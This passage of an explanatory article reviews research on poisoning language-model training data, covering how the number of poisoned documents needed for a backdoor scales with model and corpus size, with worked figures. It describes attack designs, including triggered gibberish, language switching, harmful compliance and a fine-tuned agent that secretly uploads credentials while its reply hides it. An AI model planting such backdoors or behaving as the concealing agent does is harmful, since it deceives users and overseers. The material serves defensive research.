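# How data poisoning vulnerability scales with model size and training set size

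## Background: poisoned training data, backdoors and how they are measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model later behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers were already demonstrating such attacks on small classifiers in 2012. The risk is greater for large language models because their developers collect more text from the open web than anyone can read through. Experiments are needed to determine how much poisoned data an attacker needs and whether that amount grows with the model and its training set. If it grows in proportion, the largest models are protected by their size, but if it stays constant, an attack that works on a small laboratory model may need no more poisoned data to work on a large one.

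### From web text to an assistant

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *N-gram Language Models* (2026). In practice, the model works with tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of training runs, estimates that a token is about 0.75 English words. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, so a "13B" model has 13 billion parameters.

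Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text, the corpus. At every position, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers can use trillions of tokens because the next token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. To change that, developers add post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

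Outsiders can access pretraining data far more easily than post-training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes pretraining text as plentiful, low-quality raw internet data, and post-training examples as fewer and higher in quality. Anyone can publish a web page, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that such a page might end up in a model's training data. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

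In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat post-training data as private and usually safe, and the attacker in their experiments poisons only the pretraining corpus. This assumption is a sensible default, but it doesn't always hold. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that companies often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker could conceivably become one.

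### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a particular string or feature. The behaviour itself is called the payload.

To plant one of their backdoors, Souly and colleagues took ordinary passages of text, inserted a fixed phrase of three Latin-looking words at a random point in each, and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. A model trained on enough of these passages learns to continue in German whenever the phrase appears. The phrase is the trigger, and the switch to German is the payload. Without the phrase, the model continues in English. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor because hardly anyone would type those three words by chance.

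According to the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues, a trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common one would disturb the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Hu and colleagues relax this condition. One of their triggers is any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear naturally on that company's machines but would seldom appear elsewhere.

Some poisoning has no trigger and just makes the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a set fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law in that fraction, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, where Δ is the relative rise in prediction error and the exponent $a$ shifted with model size and training time. The share of bad data is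 a natural variable for this kind of harm, since good and bad text affect the same predictions. But almost no clean text contains a backdoor's trigger, so there is no reason to assume in advance that the share of bad data also governs backdoors.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. This measure alone is not enough. If the planted behaviour is answering in German, a model that always answered in German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also measure clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the planted behaviour stays absent, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for inputs containing a string that resembles the trigger.

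Suppose a tester tries the German backdoor on 100 English prompts with the trigger, 100 without it and 100 with a lookalike phrase. If the model switches to German on 95 of the triggered prompts, the attack success rate is 95%. If it switches on 2 of the untriggered prompts, clean accuracy is 98%. If it switches on 30 of the lookalike prompts, near-trigger accuracy is only 70%, and the model has learned something closer to "odd Latin phrase" than to the exact trigger. Despite the name "accuracy", a high score on any of these measures is good for the attacker.

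Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues draw 32 responses to each prompt and count the prompt as a success if at least one response contains the payload. They reason that a deployed model will receive the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A backdoor that produced the payload in 5% of responses would score about 81% on this measure if the responses were independent, since $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$.

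Gibberish needs another yardstick. It is the payload in the largest pretraining experiments, and it comes in degrees, so researchers measure it by perplexity, a standard gauge of how badly a model predicts a piece of text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token given the preceding ones. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing at random among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues generate continuations of 300 test prompts from each model, with and without the trigger, and report the difference between the two perplexities. They count a difference above 50 as a successful attack because the text is visibly degraded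 by that point. Perplexity would be a poor test of the German backdoor, because fluent German can also have low perplexity.

Ease of measurement has also shaped which backdoors researchers test, so the best-measured ones are among the simplest. Researchers can check whether a trigger makes a model produce gibberish or switch languages while pretraining is still under way. To test a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, they have to finish pretraining and then post-train the model, because a model without safety training tends to continue harmful text with or without the trigger. This takes far more compute per measurement.

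Ordinary capability tests do little to reveal any of them. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

### Share or count: two hypotheses

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents in the training data, and the poison fraction is their share of it. With a corpus of $D$ tokens and $k$ poisoned documents of $\ell$ tokens each, the poison fraction by tokens is

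$$f = \frac{k\,\ell}{D}.$$

The poison threshold, $k^{*}$, is the smallest poison count at which models reliably learn a given backdoor in a given setup. The dispute is about how it depends on $D$:

$$\text{share hypothesis: } k^{*}(D) = \frac{f^{*}D}{\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{count hypothesis: } k^{*}(D) = k_0$$

The constants $f^{*}$ and $k_0$ depend on the backdoor and the details of training, and only experiments can determine them. Doubling the size of the corpus doubles the number of poisoned documents needed under the share hypothesis but leaves it unchanged under the count hypothesis. The threshold could also grow as $D^{\beta}$, with β between 0 and 1, in which case extra clean data would help the defender, but less than proportionally.

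The case for the share hypothesis starts from the intuition that clean data dilutes poisoned data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, describes this intuition as common but undermined by newer results. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives the hypothesis some theoretical support. It considers classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean samples to get a prediction right, then no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned samples in a training set of $N$, up to a constant factor. Once one sample in $n$ is poisoned, any batch of $n$ samples will on average contain a poisoned one, so the learner doesn't get the clean evidence it needs. Since $n$ is fixed for a given task, the limit rises in proportion to $N$.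 If a prediction takes 1,000 clean samples to learn, the limit is on the order of 1,000 poisoned samples in a training set of a million, and 10,000 in a set of ten million.

Wang and colleagues proved the relation for several simple classification problems. It does not carry over to backdoors in language models without further argument, because it concerns an attacker who wants to spoil a prediction that many clean training examples support, and the training set contains almost no clean examples of a rare trigger. The conjecture also sets an upper limit on the amount of poisoning that the best possible defence could withstand. Ordinary pretraining is not such a defence, so it may fail with far less poisoning.

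The count hypothesis rests on the idea that a model needs a certain number of exposures to learn an association, and that unrelated text in between does little to undo it. It became central to the debate after Souly and colleagues used the same 250 documents to plant a gibberish backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

### Why the choice matters as corpora grow

The two hypotheses differ in practice mainly because models train on different amounts of text, largely as a result of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They found that both should increase in equal proportion. They estimated that a model with 1 billion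 parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with a trillion on 21.2 trillion.

The test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, with the same computing budget. "Chinchilla-optimal" has since become the usual label for training on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups have also found that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate. The best ratio seems to vary with the quality of the data, however.

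For a model with $P$ parameters, then, $D \approx 20P$. Under the share hypothesis, the threshold becomes $k^{*} \approx 20 f^{*}P/\ell$, so poisoning a model ten times larger takes ten times as much poisoned data.

The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens. Their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, has a Chinchilla-optimal corpus of 12 billion tokens. To poison 0.1% of it, an attacker must supply 12 million tokens, or about 7,100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the corpus is 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. The table gives the same calculation for two larger training runs.

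| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Documents that make up 0.1% of tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 833,000 | 0.00003% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 8.9 million | 0.000003% |

At 0.75 words per token, 260 million tokens is roughly 195 million words, all of which would have to get past a developer's filters. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, about as much text as three or four novels, which one person could produce.

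Llama 3 appears in the table because developers now go well beyond the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI puts Meta's model at 214 tokens per parameter and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 248. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters (those a model uses for a given token) in openly released models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. This trend makes such models harder to poison at a given size if the share hypothesis holds, but it doesn't change the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs if the count hypothesis holds.

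A poison fraction can be a share of tokens or of documents, and the two fractions differ when poisoned documents are longer or shorter than clean ones. For example, if clean documents averaged 840 tokens and poisoned ones averaged 1,680, then 0.1% of the tokens would be only about 0.05% of the documents.

The cause of a constant threshold along the Chinchilla line is also unclear, because a larger corpus always comes with a larger model, and Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples. Clean data may have no effect, or it may dilute the poison while the larger model's quicker learning makes up for it. Distinguishing these explanations requires training models of one size on different amounts of clean data.

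### The habit of reporting percentages

Before 2025, researchers mostly reported the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier backdoor research as concentrated on poison fractions of 5% or less, chosen to represent an outsider who could influence only a small part of the data. In a 2024 study of pretraining, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the corpus. Some studies gave a count instead, such as a 2023 paper on an instruction-tuning attack that needed as few as 100 poisoned samples.

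The percentage of training data that is poisoned is a good way to compare attacks on a single dataset. Across datasets of different sizes, it does not show how much poisoned text an attacker has to produce, and Anthropic objects that for large models it implies volumes that would probably never exist. Hu and colleagues still report percentages, from 0.1% down to 0.0005% of tokens. They trained all three of their model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues had also given every model size the same amount of text. Such experiments can show whether larger models are easier to poison, but they cannot separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the number of poisoned tokens, because the two rise and fall together when the dataset size is fixed.

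## Pretraining: does the number of poisoned documents matter, or their share?

Separating the two hypotheses requires holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the amount of clean text. Souly and colleagues did this in October 2025, in the largest study of pretraining poisoning up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, regardless of its size.

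### The 72 training runs

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. All four sizes trained on Chinchilla-optimal corpora, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount of text. This gave eight pairings of model and corpus, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each pairing was tested with three poison counts, for a total of 24 configurations. The researchers trained three models per configuration from different random seeds, because otherwise identical training runs can differ by chance.

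The attack trains the model to output gibberish when it sees a trigger. It comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2025), the conference version of the 2024 study that gave the attacker 0.1% of the corpus. Each poisoned document contains some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Anthropic suggests that someone could use such a backdoor by putting the trigger on a website, which would make models unusable when they retrieve the page. The researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it in any checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training.

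Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random through the whole corpus, so a model halfway through training had been trained on about half of them, whatever its size. The larger models had more clean text between poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the average gap was 48 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and about a billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

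All four model sizes learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, and a rise of 50 counts as success. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest model's standard corpus but only 0.00016% in that of the largest, 13-billion-parameter model. If 250 documents had been just enough for the smallest model and success depended on their share, the largest would have needed about 5,400. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested the same kind of attack at shares as low as 0.001%, about six times the share in the largest model's run, although their backdoor also had to survive post-training.

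The runs with half and double the data allow a stricter comparison because model size stays the same. The shares in this table are calculated from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Backdoor learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 100 | 0.0028% | no |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 250 | 0.0018% | yes |
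| 2 billion | 20 billion | 100 | 0.00084% | no |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 250 | 0.00053% | yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | yes |

At both smaller model sizes, the attack failed at the higher share of poisoned tokens and succeeded at the lower one. A fixed threshold share can't explain this, even if the threshold differs by model size, so the simple form of the share hypothesis is wrong for this backdoor.

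### How many poisoned documents a model sees before the backdoor appears

The researchers also tested every model at regular intervals during training. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the trigger had almost no effect on any of the four model sizes until 20–25% of the way through training. Its effect then rose steeply in all four, and by the end it raised perplexity by roughly 355 to 460. The curves for the four sizes overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart.

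The runs with 250 documents are less uniform. The 2-billion-parameter model started to respond to the trigger at about 45% of training, the two largest models at 55–60%, and the 600-million-parameter model only at about 75%. The smallest model had trained on nearly 190 poisoned documents before it responded, and the largest on around 140 or 150. The smallest model's perplexity rise reached about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. So 250 documents were enough at every size, but the margin was smaller for the smallest model.

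Souly and colleagues then plotted the same results against the number of poisoned documents each model had trained on so far. The curves for the 250-document and 500-document runs nearly coincide, especially for the larger models. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor's effect began to rise after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in both kinds of run, even though the 250-document runs had by then covered twice as much clean text. In the 600-million-parameter model, the rise began between 150 and 250 poisoned documents on all three of its corpora. The researchers conclude that a backdoor becomes effective once a model has trained on a fixed number of poisoned examples.

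These curves help explain the failure at 100 documents, which is just short of the number at which the larger models started to respond. The experiment compared only three counts of poisoned documents, so the final results show only that the threshold lies above 100 and no higher than 250. It could be 110 for one model and 240 for another, and the outcomes would look the same. The term "near-constant" in the paper's title is therefore compatible with thresholds that differ by more than a factor of two.

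Reading exact thresholds from the curves would be risky. A model that has seen 125 poisoned documents halfway through training differs from one that has finished training on 125, partly because the size of parameter updates usually changes during training. Finding the threshold would require training more models with, for example, 125, 150 and 200 poisoned documents.

Another weakness is that the success measure is an average over 300 prompts, so it does not show how often the trigger works. A rise of 240 could mean the text was fairly garbled after every prompt, or complete nonsense after some and fluent after the rest.

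### A second backdoor: switching from English to German

Learning to produce gibberish is unusual because the model only has to stop predicting sensible text. To check that the result was not specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German, which requires the model to produce a different kind of coherent text.

Training more large models from scratch would have been expensive, so the researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, after 71,000 of its 143,000 batches (a batch is the group of texts used for one parameter update), with poisoned samples mixed in. The share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs.

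All these runs had the same length, so the runs with a lower share also contained fewer poisoned samples. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared checkpoints at which different runs had seen the same number of poisoned samples. A model sees 300 poisoned samples within its first 6,000 samples at a 5% share, and within its first 300,000 at 0.1%. The attack success rates at matching counts were similar despite this fifty-fold difference in the amount of clean text. The poisoned models also kept writing English when the trigger was absent or when a lookalike phrase replaced it. The main exception was that models needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch, which would be unlikely in a real attack.

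The researchers fitted a formula to their Pythia results. It includes the number of poisoned samples but not the dataset size. They warn that slightly different results, or a different choice of permitted mathematical operations, could have produced a different formula.

The model's size is fixed in this test, so the result can't be due to larger models learning faster. But the runs were short. The paper gives their length as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. Even 300 steps is only about 0.6 billion tokens, and Pythia had already trained on nearly 150 billion before the first poisoned sample. The total amount of clean text therefore hardly differed between runs, although the amount separating the poisoned samples differed greatly. Souly and colleagues also started from an earlier and a later checkpoint, again with little effect on the number of poisoned batches needed. In a real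 attack on a large corpus, however, the gaps between poisoned documents could be longer than this entire test. The 13-billion-parameter model in the from-scratch runs trained on more clean text between two poisoned documents than Pythia did in 300 steps.

### Model size and corpus size grew together

The from-scratch runs do include gaps this long, but the largest models always had the longest gaps. The flat result could therefore mean either that clean text has no effect, or that it dilutes the poison but larger models learn quickly enough to offset this.

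A simple formula shows why these are hard to tell apart. Suppose the poison threshold $k^{*}$ depends on the number of tokens in the corpus, $D$, and the number of parameters, $P$, in this way:

$$k^{*} = c\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{P^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent β measures how strongly clean text dilutes the poison, γ measures how much less poison a larger model needs, and $c$ is a constant. Under Chinchilla-optimal training, $D = 20P$, so the threshold is proportional to $P^{\beta-\gamma}$. If the threshold stays flat as models grow, β and γ are about equal, but they could both be zero or both be, for example, 0.3.

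Only the runs with half and double data vary the corpus size while holding the model fixed, and their corpora differ by a factor of four. At 600 million parameters, the attack failed with 100 documents in the 6-billion-token corpus, so the threshold there is above 100. It succeeded with 250 documents in the 24-billion-token corpus, so that threshold is at most 250. Quadrupling the text therefore raised the threshold by less than a factor of 2.5, so β is below $\log 2.5/\log 4 \approx 0.66$. The training curves suggest a tighter limit. If the backdoor appeared between 150 and 250 documents on every corpus, the threshold rose by at most a factor of 1.7, and β is below about 0.37.

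That leaves room for real dilution. With β at 0.3, doubling the corpus would raise the threshold by 23%, which would be almost impossible to see in these plots. Going from 12 billion tokens to 260 billion would raise it 2.5-fold. The threshold would still stay constant if the 13-billion-parameter model could learn the backdoor from 40% as much poison as the 600-million-parameter model, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

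One pair of configurations differs mainly in model size. The 600-million-parameter model on double data was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on half data was trained on 20 billion. The smaller model began to respond after 150 to 250 poisoned documents and the larger one after 100 to 200. This is weak evidence that larger models need fewer poisoned documents, because the ranges overlap and the training sets are not quite equal in size.

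Souly and colleagues recognise the problem when they discuss earlier work on model size, writing that larger models may be easier to poison if clean data has at least a small dampening effect. Anthropic summarises the study more bluntly: "Model size does not matter for poisoning success". That describes the outcome when model size and training data increase together. It is not a finding about size alone, because no set of runs isolated its effect.

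Even if this objection is correct, an attack that keeps working with 250 documents gets no harder as developers enlarge their models and corpora in step. Within the range Souly and colleagues tested, this holds whichever explanation is right. They go further and argue that the attack gets easier, since a larger corpus offers more places to insert the same few documents.

The flat result is a less secure guide when developers depart from the Chinchilla ratio, which is now common. The double-data runs reached 40 tokens per parameter, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had more than 200. Training a small model on a very large corpus adds clean text without adding parameters. If the effects of more clean text and more parameters were cancelling out in the from-scratch runs, such a model would be harder to poison than the flat result suggests.

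### Follow-up work and criticism

The closest thing to a larger follow-up is in *Gaperon* (2025), a report on open French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers trained them on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, with more than 1,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model. They added two harmless backdoors, one that switches English text to French and one that switches it to German, using poisoned data from the UK AI Security Institute. Each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned samples spread through the corpus, and each sample was used once in training.

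On 1,000 test documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger worked 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. So a model can learn a backdoor from single exposures scattered across trillions of tokens, and even the small model learned it well despite training on a huge amount of clean text.

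But 25,600 samples is about a hundred times the number that Souly and colleagues needed to make models output gibberish, and *Gaperon* did not test smaller amounts. If the threshold were 250 documents at 260 billion tokens and grew in proportion to the corpus, it would reach about 1,900 documents at 2 trillion tokens and 3,800 at 4 trillion, still far below 25,600. Both hypotheses therefore predict that the attack in *Gaperon* would succeed, as far as different payloads can be compared. Runs with a few hundred samples on the same corpora would have been much more informative.

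Hu and colleagues followed the original design more closely, but with a more demanding payload. The poison was meant to make an agent, a model that operates a computer, run a command of the attacker's choosing. In one set of runs, they trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Chinchilla-optimal corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively. With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never produced the command, even with 32 attempts at each prompt, so 250 documents are not enough for every attack. The researchers report these results only after post-training, so it is unclear at which stage the attack failed. The models may never have learned the behaviour, or later training may have removed it.

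Hu and colleagues also tried 50,000 poisoned documents with a rare-string trigger at all three model sizes. The agents produced the command at least once on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These rates should be similar if only the number of poisoned documents matters, but each comes from a single training run, and results can vary widely between runs. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times with 0.1% of its tokens poisoned, the rates ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The results at 50,000 documents are therefore too noisy to be evidence for or against the hypothesis that only the number matters.

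*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish, not steal data, and that these models were much smaller than the leading ones. It accepts that the result makes attacks through the training data more plausible, but argues that the finding does not show that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model. Anthropic had given a similar caveat, noting that earlier researchers found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish.

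The most direct challenge to counting documents comes from fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues describe an attack that gives a model a favourable attitude towards a chosen subject, such as a country or a politician. The team's follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, reports that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The team concludes that its attack depends on the percentage of poison. That comparison alone can't show this, because the results would also match if 2,000 examples were already more than enough. But unlike the gibberish backdoor, this attack shifts the model's behaviour broadly, without needing a rare trigger, so ordinary examples may counteract it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), another fine-tuning study, found that success depended on the amount of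 clean data as well as the number of poisoned examples, and that adding clean data could strengthen or weaken the effect.

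## Fine-tuning: how clean data changes the number needed

Fine-tuning takes so little compute that researchers can repeat a run many times and change the amount of data a hundredfold while keeping the model the same. In the pretraining runs, the corpus for any one model varied only by a factor of four, so Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of two finished assistants. They found that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depended on the size of the dataset. However, that number varies a great deal between attacks, and in some experiments extra clean data makes a backdoor stronger.

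### A hundredfold range of dataset sizes

Souly and colleagues mainly targeted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant from Meta. They fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger, the same three Latin-looking words as in their German backdoor. Most of each dataset was ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The poisoned examples were harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer. For every poisoned example, the researchers also added a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal, which gave the model direct evidence that the trigger made the difference.

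They varied the total dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, trained on each dataset for one pass, and took the median of five runs per setting. The attack's success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples along nearly the same curve at every dataset size. The models also kept refusing most harmful requests that lacked the trigger or contained a similar phrase. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger, but refused all of those without it and 93% of those with a similar phrase.

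Souly and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Dataset size again made little difference, although this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama. OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models, so they could not determine why.

They also trained the German backdoor into GPT-3.5-Turbo. The clean examples were English questions with English answers, and each poisoned example had the trigger after the question and a German translation of the answer. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05–0.09% of the largest. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, a threshold of 50 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset would have become 5,000 in the largest.

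This limits the possible effect of dilution more tightly than the pretraining runs do. Even if the true threshold rose from 50 in the smallest dataset to 90 in the largest, it grew only as the dataset size to the power 0.13, whereas the pretraining curves allowed an exponent of up to about 0.37.

The runs are limited evidence about real post-training. At 100,000 examples, most poison counts in the German test were tried only once. The clean data was also narrow. Fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 examples without any poison cut its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 95% to 50%, partly because the model had trouble answering with a letter, a format missing from the fine-tuning data. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate and the order of the data, so the counts apply only to poison scattered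 evenly through the data at a given learning rate.

### A formula for the threshold

Souly and colleagues summarised these results with symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data. For Llama the search produced

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the poison count (not, as in the pretraining section, an exponent for dilution). Without poison, β is 0 and the success rate is $0.86/n$, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.86, so the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate climbs towards a ceiling of 86%.

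To find the poison count that gives 80% success, set ASR to 0.80 and take logarithms:

$$0.86^{\beta}\,\ln n = \ln\frac{0.86}{0.80} \approx 0.0723 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \approx \frac{\ln(\ln n / 0.0723)}{0.151}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, $\ln n$ is 6.91 and β is about 30. For $n = 100{,}000$, $\ln n$ is 11.5 and β is about 34.

| Dataset size | Poisoned examples for 80% success (Llama formula) | Share of the dataset |
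|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.034% |

The threshold grows extremely slowly, like $\log\log n$. Squaring the dataset size, for example from 1,000 to a million, raises the threshold by fewer than five poisoned examples.

There is little reason to trust the exact form of the Llama formula. Souly and colleagues caution, as they do for their Pythia formula, that many other formulas would fit about as well. A power law with an exponent of 0.023 would also raise the threshold from 30 to 34 between the smallest and largest datasets. They also say they chose the simplest adequate formula that included dataset size, so its inclusion is weak evidence that clean data has any effect.

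The corresponding formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo is $\text{ASR} = (2/n)^{0.9^{\beta}}$. It gives thresholds of about 32 to 37, well below the 50 to 90 that the researchers observed. Rounding could explain the gap, because changing the base from 0.9 to 0.95 would raise the thresholds to 65 to 76. The formulas are therefore more useful for estimating how slowly the threshold grows than for predicting its value for a particular model.

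### A backdoor that needed about a thousand examples

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of poisoned examples that contain only a word of agreement and no harmful text, reports that fine-tuning attacks in earlier work often succeeded with tens of poisoned samples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a much higher threshold in *SilentCall*.

In their attack, someone publishes a fine-tuned agent that works normally until the date in its instructions reaches 2026. After that, the agent adds a command that uploads the user's credentials, and its reply mentions only the legitimate work. The researchers generated several thousand software-engineering conversations and made two training examples from each. The benign one had a date between 2018 and 2025. The poisoned one differed only in its 2026 date, the extra command and that command's output.

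They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 161 times to test whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters. Each run used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. They considered the backdoor installed if the agent issued the malicious command on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that mark, even when it had few benign examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. With the smallest benign set, 750 poisoned examples would be 49% of the data, yet two runs succeeded when between 15% and 25% of their data was poisoned. Those two runs had at most about 1,060 poisoned examples, since no run had more than 3,181 benign ones. A low share therefore did not prevent success once there were enough poisoned examples, as Pallakonda and colleagues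 conclude.

One of their supporting arguments is weaker. They report no steady trend when runs are grouped by share, because 22 of 48 runs succeeded at a share of 25–35% but only 6 of 17 at 35–45%. That dip could easily be chance, and across the whole range success rises from 0 of 18 runs below 15% to 4 of 4 above 65%. The share and the count tend to rise together in this design, so a trend in one is hard to distinguish from a trend in the other. The sweep also covers only a fourfold range of benign data, so it tests dilution much less severely than the Llama and GPT-3.5 runs, which cover a hundredfold range.

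Even poison counts much higher than 750 did not work reliably, so 750 is not a threshold. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so no one could have used the loss to identify which agents had the backdoor.

Even so, the lowest count that ever worked is roughly ten times the threshold for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo. Several differences in design could explain this:

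- The trigger is harder to pick out. The three Latin-looking words never occur in the clean data, while every benign example in the SilentCall data also has a date, sometimes one in 2025. The model has to learn that one changed digit matters.
- The payload is more exact. GPT-3.5-Turbo could already write German and only had to learn when to do so. The agent had to learn a specific command and issue it in addition to the correct one.
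- The bar for success was 90%, compared with 80% for the German backdoor.

Batch size probably contributes too. The German runs updated the model after every example, so 50 to 90 poisoned examples meant 50 to 90 updates on poisoned data. Pallakonda and colleagues used batches of 32 and two passes through the data. At that setting, 750 poisoned and 795 benign examples produce about 97 updates, with around 16 poisoned examples in each. The two attacks are therefore much closer in number of updates than in number of poisoned examples. But batch size can't be the full explanation, because runs with 3,181 benign examples and fewer than 750 poisoned ones failed despite making at least 200 updates.

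Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time. Training the same agent with a rare phrase as its trigger would show how much of the difference comes from the date. Until someone does that, the SilentCall result is best read as evidence that a threshold can be high even when clean data barely affects it.

### Clean data ties the behaviour to the trigger

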